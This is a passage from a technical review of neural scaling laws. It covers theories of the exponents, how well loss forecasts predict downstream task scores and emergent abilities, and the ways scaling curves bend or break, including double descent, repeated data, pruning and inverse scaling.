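Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103. They then trained GPT-2-style models on increasing amounts of each dataset. The table lists the calculated exponents, plus or minus one standard error, beside 95% intervals for the trained models' exponents.

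| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, decay of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ, decay of entropy | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Calculated exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Trained models, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Trained models, all points in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times longer, which cuts the reducible loss by 35%. The agreement is good for smaller training sets but weakens when the fit includes larger ones. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the usable context approaches the longest passage the model can read, because more text can't extend the usable context past that limit.

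They also have evidence for the mechanism itself. As training data increases, a model's loss after 5 tokens of context falls along a different curve from its loss after 50. When they rescaled the amount of data by n^(2β) and the loss by n^(−γ), the curves for all context lengths nearly coincided. A LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories was an exception. Its curves matched best with β near 0.65, for which the formula gives an exponent of 0.25, but its overall loss still fell at a rate compatible with 0.185.

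The calculation depends partly on trained models. There are far too many possible contexts to count, so the group estimated γ from how a trained model's loss falls as it reads more context. Anyone using the method must therefore first train at least one good model on a large sample. For WikiText, the main estimate of γ uses only three context lengths, and the estimate of β uses six distances of up to 32 tokens. The group did not adjust either number to fit the learning curves, but they had some freedom in choosing the range for each estimate. For both γ and the learning curves, they also fitted power laws to the total losses without subtracting a floor. This tends to lower the exponents, but the two effects may partly cancel.

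The formula applies only when data is the limiting resource and the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. If the model learns slowly, a different exponent applies, which the two text statistics do not determine. The GPT-2-style model learned fast enough for contexts of up to 12 tokens in TinyStories. But the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and the largest GPT-2-style model had 600 million parameters. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and read passages of more than 100,000 tokens. The theory also does not predict the floor or the coefficient of the power law, so even a developer who trusts the exponent has to fit both to forecast a loss.

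### Power laws from data that has none

The manifold account needs smooth data, and both the skills model and Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation need power laws in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* used data with no power laws. The researchers joined about 8,000 points with 50,000 random links and generated sequences by stepping from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Every point has a similar number of links, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially.

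The losses of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next point still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve with the same number of constants fitted worse, with a mean squared error about 7 times the power law's for model size and 24 times for data.

A power law in the amount of data, D, is not surprising here, because a program that only counts how often each step occurs has a reducible loss proportional to 1/D. Bahri and colleagues derive the same exponent of 1 for a model of fixed size. The transformers improved more slowly than the counting program, with an exponent of 0.75.

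A simpler model gives a power law from unstructured data too. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri, 2026) analyses a perceptron, a single-layer classifier, whose inputs are strings of random +1s and −1s. The paper derives an exponent of 1/2 for the amount of data and attributes it to gradient descent, the usual training method, which tends to find solutions that separate the classes by a wide margin. It also reports related power laws in deep image classifiers but does not test language models.

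These results show that a scaling law can arise without power laws in the data, and that nobody can infer the cause of a scaling law from its shape. They don't refute Cagnetta and colleagues, because in a random walk only the current point matters. A longer context cannot help, so the loss must come from a source that their formula leaves out.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* also trained two-layer transformers on web text, and then on text from increasingly simple language models, down to one that chooses each token based only on the one before. The exponent for model size changed steadily with the complexity of the text, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. If long-range correlations set the exponent for data, removing them should have changed it. But the comparison is only rough, because these fits gave each model size its own floor.

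### Are the exponents universal?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the text at all. They write the loss as a sum of a floor and three terms:

L = L₀ + c₁/m + c₂/ℓ + c₃/D^(1/3)

The width term comes from superposition. The second term reflects the number of layers, ℓ, which they believe reduce error mainly by averaging, as repeated measurements do. The third comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As predictions approach certainty, the signal for further improvement fades, so training slows predictably. In this view, changing the text or architecture changes the coefficients but not the exponents.

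When width and depth are well balanced, the first two terms combine into one proportional to N^(−1/3). Model size and data should then grow in proportion to each other, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, and the reducible loss should fall as C^(−1/6). That exponent, about 0.167, is within the range of 0.16 to 0.18 that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* obtained from the Chinchilla data.

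Liu fitted about 200 of the Chinchilla runs with the exponents left free and got 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The first two agree with the theory, though the depth exponent is uncertain. The third is close to the predicted 1/3 but differs from it by more than three times the stated error. Liu's explanation is that the theory concerns the sum of the learning rates over a run, which is only roughly proportional to D. Liu and Gore could calculate that sum for four Pythia models and found exponents between 0.31 and 0.37.

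Cagnetta and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence against universal exponents. On their first five points, the intervals for the TinyStories and WikiText exponents do not overlap, and both are far below 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training. On this view, the exponent depends on the text early on, while the model spreads its probabilities widely, and becomes 1/3 later, as its predictions sharpen. If so, a curve fitted to early training would predict too little improvement later. Liu and Gore leave open what determines when the first stage ends and the second begins.

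The two theories also disagree about repeated text. Liu and Gore infer that the number of training steps matters more than the amount of new text, provided the text is good and varied enough. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, repeating the same text does not reduce the random error in its correlations, so only new text can extend the usable context. Training a model on a fixed text for more and more steps would help decide between the theories, if the model is large enough that its size does not limit the result.

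### Locating a bend in advance

The exponents of 1 and 1/3 match the Chinchilla data well, but DeepMind had published that data years before the theory. Sharma and Kaplan calculated an exponent for language from a separate measurement, but got only a loose lower bound. Of these calculations, only Cagnetta and colleagues' came close to the exponents of trained language models without using the models' learning curves, and it covers two small collections of text.

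Each account also implies that the power law ends somewhere. Sharma and Kaplan expect it to hold until the loss reaches the entropy of the data, at a model size that grows exponentially with the manifold's dimension. They add that the curve could flatten sooner if the manifold has further, very thin dimensions that only large models can resolve. Nobody knows the dimension of text well enough to calculate where the power law would end. Superposition should stop limiting the loss once a network is wide enough to give every feature its own direction. Liu cannot estimate how many features language requires, and has seen no sign that existing models are near that width.

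In WikiText, the correlations between tokens weaken at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond it. If Cagnetta and colleagues' formula holds, the exponent for data should change when the usable context passes that distance. Their training sets were too small to test this. A researcher can find the distance by counting tokens, but would still need some training runs to work out how much text a model needs before its usable context extends that far.

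## Does a forecast of loss tell what a model can do?

A scaling law forecasts the average loss over a large body of text, whether its exponent comes from a theory or from a fit. Developers and their customers care more about downstream capability, which is performance on tasks such as passing an exam or writing working code. Forecasting it usually requires a second relation, between loss and task scores, which researchers have found much harder to determine.

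### Two steps from compute to a score

In the usual forecast, a developer first estimates the planned model's loss from its compute. The developer then plots the task scores of existing models against their losses, fits a curve, and reads off the score at the estimated loss. The curve is often an S-shaped logistic function:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which the model has made half of that gain, and k sets the steepness.

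Loss does contain a lot of information about scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 tasks, models with the same loss had nearly the same score, whatever their size. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, later work found that this also holds when the architecture or even the tokenizer changes, as long as the training data stays the same.

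Predicting what a model can do from its loss is still less reliable than predicting the loss itself, partly because the loss averages over all kinds of text. If one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, cutting the loss on those tokens from 2 nats to 1 lowers the average loss by only 0.001 nats. Current forecasts of loss are not accurate enough to resolve a difference that small.

Scores can also change a lot over a small range of loss. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the forecast losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by 0.026 nats, but the models' MMLU scores differ by 7.6 points. If loss explains the whole difference, a 1% error in the forecast loss (about 0.02 nats) could shift the predicted MMLU score by nearly six points.

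The relation between loss and task performance also changes with the text used to measure the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used a test of conversational question answering to compare models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, two large text collections. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models scored higher for a given loss, but when they measured it on computer code, the C4 models scored higher.

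### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which a forecast from small models would have failed. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As compute increases, the score stays near the level of guessing up to some point, then climbs well above that level.

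Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers was a prominent example. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters to score higher. On MMLU, models from the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families did no better than guessing when trained with about 10²² operations or fewer, but far better with 3 to 5 × 10²³. The threshold for a task is not fixed, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

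They had already considered whether the scores were misleading. For six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they measured the loss on the correct answers. This loss fell even among small models whose scores had not changed. But they could not use the decrease to predict how much compute a model would need before its score rose.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo built on this observation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the models improve smoothly and that the jumps come from how researchers score them.

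Suppose a correct answer is k tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If the scorer gives credit only when the whole answer matches, and errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is

accuracy = p^k = e^(−kL)

where L = −ln p is the loss per token of the answer. The table shows a hypothetical series of models on a task with ten-token answers. Each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss.

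| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Loss per answer token | Chance of getting a token right | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 82% | 1.8 | 13.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 1.0 | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 60.7% |

The loss follows a perfect power law, and the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. But the share of fully correct answers is close to zero for the first three models and reaches 61% by the sixth. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would very probably score exactly zero, so they would appear to lack the ability completely.

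Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. They kept the models' answers but scored each one by how many tokens would have to change to make it correct, and the sudden gains became gradual. They then used the all-or-nothing score again, with many more test questions, and even the smallest models got some right. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the jumps that an earlier hand count had identified appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. The team also created jumps in image classifiers by giving credit for a set of images only if the network classified every one correctly.

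They acknowledged that the independence assumption is false for real text, but the resulting curves looked much like the published ones. They claimed only that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that such abilities are impossible.

### Objections to the explanation

For many tasks, the strict rule measures what users want. Wei argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 doesn't help. A smooth score can also mislead. A model that writes 2,135 when the right answer is 8,135 gets only one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 6,000. Wei agreed that a smooth score would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict the strict one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

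In the table, a researcher can easily predict the strict score by extrapolating the loss per token, because the answers are known to have ten tokens. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) notes that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a long series of correct steps that nobody knows how to list in advance. The post compares this to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher with training, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises abruptly. A coach must know the hurdle's height to forecast when the athlete will clear it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the abrupt improvement, which is too late to forecast it.

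Du and colleagues found jumps in performance that the scoring rule does not seem to explain. On MMLU, on school-level mathematics problems, and on a Chinese counterpart of each, their models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, they also measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer. They found the same threshold with both measures, even though both are continuous.

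Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. In Du and colleagues' runs, the Brier score also started to improve before the threshold, but this need not mean that the models had learned anything about the questions. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% gets a better score, 0.75, although it is no more likely to choose the right answer.

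Chance differences between training runs can also affect which abilities a model acquires. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that were trained to add numbers and differ only in their random seed. On a test of longer numbers, the models' results form two clusters, which remain separate when measured by a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in the answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts such split results among the evidence that some discontinuities are real. For such abilities, a forecast could at best give the probability that a model will acquire them in a particular run.

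### Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

The p^k argument applies to answers with several parts, but Wei and colleagues had also found jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the model makes a single choice. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the step in scoring such tests at which predictability disappears. They scored five families of models on 12 benchmarks. At each step of the calculation, from the probability of the correct answer to the final accuracy, they measured how consistently the result for each question rose with training compute.

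On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer rose consistently with compute (a rank correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. This probability is relative to all the text the model could have produced. When the researchers measured it relative to the listed options instead, the share fell to 40%. Scoring answers only as right or wrong weakened the relation with compute further.

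The cause is how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives four options probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, and the first is correct, so the model chooses correctly. A larger model gives the same options 40%, 45%, 10% and 5%. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen from 1.20 to 0.92 nats, but it chooses the wrong option. If it had given each wrong option 20%, it would have chosen correctly with the same loss. Pretraining loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, so it does not measure how a model divides the rest among specific wrong answers.

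Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because shifts of probability between wrong options do not cancel out. Such a shift changes accuracy only if one of those options is close to overtaking the correct answer. The Brier score did not restore the relation either, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varies by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that such forecasts would be accurate enough.

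### Forecasting how often a model succeeds

The best-known forecast of a capability is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It concerns HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and the pass rate, which is the share of attempts at a problem that produce working code. OpenAI fitted the formula

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = a·C^(−b)

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The p^k argument suggests a formula of this kind, because it makes −ln(accuracy) proportional to the loss on the answer. With an exponent of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, a thousand times the compute would divide the left side by four. If it fell from 4 to 1, a typical pass rate would rise from 1.8% to 37%.

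OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The published graph shows only the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's result lies very close to the curve. OpenAI reports that the other predictions were almost as good, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

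This is good evidence that some success rates can be forecast over a long range of compute, but the conditions were restrictive. Every small model in the fit had to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that this limits the method to tasks on which today's models already have some success. The average logarithm also differs from the share of attempts that succeed. If a model always solves one problem and solves another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 50.5%, but its average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 10%.

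In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analysed benchmark scores from about 100 publicly available models instead of training new ones. They found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences in scores. Within a family of models, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but some families gained more from the same compute than others. Scores on several supposedly emergent tasks followed an S-shaped curve in these factors, so the researchers could fit the curve to weaker models and use it to forecast the scores of stronger ones.

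They also used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would perform as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps. Those scores don't exist before a model is trained. A developer could forecast them from compute, but only with smaller models of the same family, and the relation between compute and scores can change if the developer changes the training recipe.

### How many tasks follow a smooth curve?

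Successful forecasts for selected tasks leave open how common predictable tasks are. Lourie and colleagues examined the 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues, which had forecast loss to within 0.7%. The score was close to a straight-line function of the exponentiated loss on only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, had no trend, or jumped suddenly.

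The same task can show a different trend in another experiment, as Lourie and colleagues describe for three of the ten tasks that also appeared in a second study. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which offered more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

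The 39% figure depends on the models, the format of the questions and the range of losses, so it is not a general rate for language models. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might look smooth in a better experiment, and Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. A developer still cannot assume that a new task will be predictable, and has to check it on a series of models first.

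### Forecasts that skip the loss

A newer approach is to fit task scores directly to compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. On a test with four options, an accuracy of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20. They then fitted

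−ln(rescaled score) = A/C^α

They used runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the score. Errors on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on school-level mathematics. On one coding test the error was 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the score.

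Krajewski and colleagues also compared the direct fit with two versions of the two-step method. The direct fit had an average relative error of 2.0%, against 6.4% and 6.7% for the two-step versions. The two-step curves often matched the existing runs well but extrapolated badly. The researchers attribute this to the second step amplifying errors from the first.

These results are more favourable than those of Lourie and colleagues, but the conditions were easier. The group extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with OpenAI's 1,000. The fits excluded every run that scored less than five points above guessing, because those scores were too noisy. When the group trained models on C4 alone, their scores on code and mathematics stayed at the level of guessing, so the curves hold only for a particular mix of training text. The curves also describe models before post-training, which can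 change task scores considerably.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network, trained on the records of 144 training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts the task scores for the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. It also performed well on tasks left out of its training data and on models up to 12 times larger than any in that data.

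The comparison gives a direct estimate of how weak the second step is. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves the true loss at each point, which a real forecaster would not have, and the curves were still off by 3.56 points. A version of the network given only earlier task scores, and no losses, achieved about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curves. Adding the average loss to those scores did not help, but adding the losses on individual tokens did.

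The network needs results from the first fifth of training, so it is a tool for monitoring a run. It covers only classification tasks, and some of its errors are small because the scores hardly vary. On MMLU, its error is 2.0 points, compared with 3.9 for always guessing the average score from the training data. When Hu and colleagues used it to choose which of two training configurations would finish with the higher score, it was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

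### What a developer can forecast before training

A developer can forecast an average over many tasks more reliably than a single score. Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks, many of which were irregular individually. If the forecasts for 46 tasks each had an independent error of about 5 points, the error in their average would be about 0.7 points. Real errors are partly shared across tasks, so averaging reduces them less. A developer who looks only at the average could also miss a sharp improvement on one task, because a jump of 40 points on one of 46 tasks raises the average by less than a point.

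Forecasts of individual scores can also work if smaller models already score above chance. Researchers can sometimes extend these forecasts to problems a model rarely solves by letting it try many times. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, about 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. But somebody must already have thought of the ability and found a way to test it.

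Nobody can yet forecast from the loss which new abilities a larger model will have, or when they will appear. Two models trained on the same data that reach equal loss should have the same abilities, including untested ones. But a developer planning a model with a lower loss than any before it has no model of equal loss to examine. Windows on Theory concludes that even a precise forecast of the loss may not reveal which tasks the new model will solve that a model with a tenth of its compute cannot.

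Experts have also misjudged what more compute would do. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the reason, and recommended trying a model that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, after training with about eight times as much compute.

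## When and how do scaling laws break down?

The advice to redesign GPT-3 for the Word in Context test assumed that scores would stay flat as models grew, but they later rose. Any extrapolation can fail this way, because a fitted curve describes only the models it was fitted to. The curve may bend or reverse at a scale nobody has tried. A developer may also run out of new text, change the training method, or start spending compute on something that the formula leaves out. Small models can reveal some of these failures in advance, but only theory could predict the others.

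### Curves that bend

The best-known bend in a scaling curve is double descent. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers and translation models of increasing size on fixed data sets. As the models grew, test error often fell, rose, and then fell again. Error peaked when a network was just large enough to fit its training data almost perfectly. At that size, only a few parameter settings fit the data, including any mistakes in it, and those settings tend to give erratic predictions for new inputs. A much larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find smoother ones.

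The effect also occurs in linear regression, where a statistical formula gives its size. Suppose there are 100 examples with independent, normally distributed inputs and noisy labels. With 50 parameters, the noise adds about 1.0 times its variance to the expected squared error. It adds 10 times its variance with 90 parameters and 11 times with 110, but only 1.0 times with 200 and 0.1 times with 1,000. A researcher who stopped at 90 parameters would wrongly expect larger models to keep getting worse.

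Theory does help developers anticipate double descent, because the peak in test error lies near the point where training error reaches zero, and they can watch for that point. Language models that are trained on most of their text only once stay far from it, since their training loss remains close to their held-out loss. The risk is greater when data is scarce and the model is trained on it many times.

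A power law with a floor cannot fit such a curve, because it only ever falls. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed a more flexible formula from astrophysics. With one bend, or break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the loss or error, x is the resource, a is the floor and b sets the height of the curve. The break is at x = d. Far below d, the bracket is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Far above d, the bracket raised to its power is close to (x/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. A smaller f makes the break sharper. Each further break adds another bracket with three more constants. If an exponent is negative, that part of the curve rises, so a curve with two breaks can fall, rise and fall again. Caballero and colleagues fitted such a curve to one of the translation experiments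 from the double-descent study.

They also tested the formula on a collection of image-classification curves. It extrapolated best on 69% of the tasks, compared with 14% for the best of four older formulas. But with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. Hu and colleagues had mixed results when they used the formula to predict task scores from loss. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, it was off by 2.9 points, compared with 4.0 for a logistic curve. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it was off by 6.5 points, compared with 5.0 for the logistic curve.

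### How close to a break must the measurements come?

Suppose the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.05 up to 1,000 units of compute and 0.20 after that, and a researcher has measured models only up to 100 units. If the change is gradual (f = 1), the reducible loss at 100 units is 1.4% below the simple power law. If the change is sharper (f = 0.25), the difference is only 0.0004%. If individual runs vary by 0.5%, the researcher would need more than a million runs to average the noise down to that level. But at 100,000 units, the true reducible loss would be half the simple power law's forecast.

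Caballero and colleagues measured this limit on a real task, adding four-digit numbers. They trained a very small transformer on training sets of different sizes and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size. The curve steepened at about 415 examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only by including runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break. Even with noise-free points calculated from the fitted formula, they needed points from at least 415 examples. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break far enough beyond the largest run.

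Their successor formula covers several resources at once. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, tested it on sparse parity, a task in which a network sees a string of 40 bits and must report whether four secret positions contain an odd or even number of ones. There are 91,390 sets of four positions, and knowing three of the right ones is no better than guessing, so the loss doesn't visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps. The researchers varied the network's width and the number of steps, averaging over 100 runs at each point, and the formula extrapolated well. In a noise-free simulation, it extrapolated well only when the fitted points came close enough to each break. The researchers give no general rule for how close the points must be, and a developer who hasn't yet seen the break couldn't apply such a rule.

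Sometimes a different measurement can reveal a break that the loss does not show. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that networks learning sparse parity make steady internal progress towards the secret positions while the loss stays flat. They also derived roughly how training time grows with the number of positions. This estimate gives a theoretical warning of the break, but deriving it requires the exact structure of the task, which nobody knows for web text.

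*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) treats any extrapolation from a single fitted curve as uncertain. A Bayesian forecast gives a range of possible curves instead of one. The range includes a break not yet seen in the data only if the forecaster's starting assumptions allowed for one.

Some apparent bends come from poor tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* fits laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tests them on models with up to 268 million. The researchers saw no law when they tried 4 training configurations per size, and they could not estimate one reliably with 16. A law appeared with 64, but they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, four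 random configurations would all miss that range 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% for the larger one.

### Running out of new text

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. If a developer has less text than the formula recommends, the model must read some of it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the cost of this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, using about 400 runs with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of tokens, D, with a smaller effective number:

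D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. R* is a fitted constant, about 15.4, that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. The values in the table are calculated from the formula.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of new text | Value of a further repeated token, relative to a new one |
|---|---|---|
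| 1 | 1.0 U | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 U | 82% |
| 16 | 10.6 U | 38% |
| 40 | 15.2 U | 8% |
| No limit | 16.4 U | 0% |

Training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but after about 40 passes, further repetition adds very little. For a trillion-parameter model, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended 21 trillion tokens. With four passes, a developer would need only about 5.6 trillion different tokens, and 7% more compute than under that recommendation. The scaling law can be corrected to give repeated text less value, and a similar correction gives parameters less value when a model is too large for the amount of text it is trained on.

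The formula's predicted loss levels off but never rises, whereas too many passes over the data can cause overfitting and raise the held-out loss. The 2026 formula of Caballero and colleagues has a separate term for overfitting. When they fitted both formulas to part of the data from Muennighoff and colleagues, theirs had a typical extrapolation error of 0.8%, compared with 6.2% for the older one.

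Developers can predict this failure because they know how much text they have and can calculate from the scaling law how much they need. They can also learn how repetition affects the loss by training small models many times on a small sample. Theory has been less useful, because R* is fitted to data and Liu and Gore's account of the value of repeated text conflicts with that of Cagnetta and colleagues.

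### Changing the data or the recipe

A scaling law for data usually assumes that training sets of every size are random samples from the same source. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Beyond neural scaling laws* and showed that choosing the examples can make error fall faster with dataset size than the power law predicts.

Suppose a learner must find an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1 from random points labelled "below" or "above". With n points, the nearest point on each side of the cut-off is about 1/n away on average, so the error follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to 1/n. Nearly all the points are redundant, because only the nearest one on each side matters. If someone picks out those two, the learner does as well with them as with all n.

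Sorscher and colleagues used statistical mechanics to analyse pruning, the removal of less useful examples, in a single-layer classifier. They calculated that with a good enough ranking of the examples, error could fall exponentially with the number kept. The best examples to keep are the hardest ones when data is plentiful and the easiest ones when it is scarce. They then trained image classifiers on pruned data, and the error fell faster than the power law for random samples. The gain is smaller in practice because most of the ranking methods they tried worked poorly on ImageNet. Pruning also needs a large collection to choose from. In the cut-off example, error still falls only as 1/n in the number of points collected, so pruning reduces the training needed but not the data gathering.

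Researchers could not have foreseen this improvement from learning curves for random samples, but the theory indicated it before the experiments. Once researchers have measured a few pruned sets, they can fit a new curve. Caballero and colleagues, for example, used their broken power law to extrapolate one published pruning curve accurately.

A fitted relation can also fail when a developer applies it to another family of models. Hu and colleagues fitted logistic curves and broken power laws to one collection of transformers, then used them to predict the task scores of other models. The errors were about four times as large for Pythia models and OLMo-Hybrid-7B as for new runs of the original models. OLMo-Hybrid-7B combines transformer attention layers with recurrent layers. The training text and model size changed together, and in one case the architecture changed too, so the comparison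 doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

Developers cannot predict this from measurements on the old family, and no theory described so far predicts the coefficients for a new design, so they have to run a new series of small models. Even then, the ranking of two designs can depend on scale, and a comparison at one small size could miss this. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares two positions for the normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values in a stable range, and finds that placing them before the other operations works better as models grow.

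### Tasks on which larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models perform worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks. In one, the model had to answer questions containing a negation. In another, it had to end a famous quotation with a different word, but larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending.

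Many of these tasks contain an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. One example is a two-option question about which item is not a metal. A small model guesses and scores 50%. A medium-sized model has learned to recognise metals but ignores the word "not". If it picks the metal 80% of the time, it scores 20%. A large model that notices the negation 90% of the time and recognises metals 90% of the time scores 82%. The score falls and then rises, although both abilities improve throughout.

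Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) observed such reversals in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. They tested the 11 tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much compute as the models in the contest. Performance fell and then rose on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept getting worse on only four. OpenAI later reported a similar reversal for GPT-4 on one of the prize tasks, which asks whether a bet that turned out badly was still a good decision. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 got essentially every question right.

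On the tasks where scores eventually recovered, the smaller models' scores fell steadily, so extending the trend would have predicted failure for the larger models that succeeded. The easier-task explanation suggests testing separately whether a model understands the negation and whether it knows the facts. If one of those abilities is missing in small models but improving with scale, the overall score may recover. The explanation doesn't predict the model size at which this would happen, or guarantee that scores on the remaining four tasks will ever recover.

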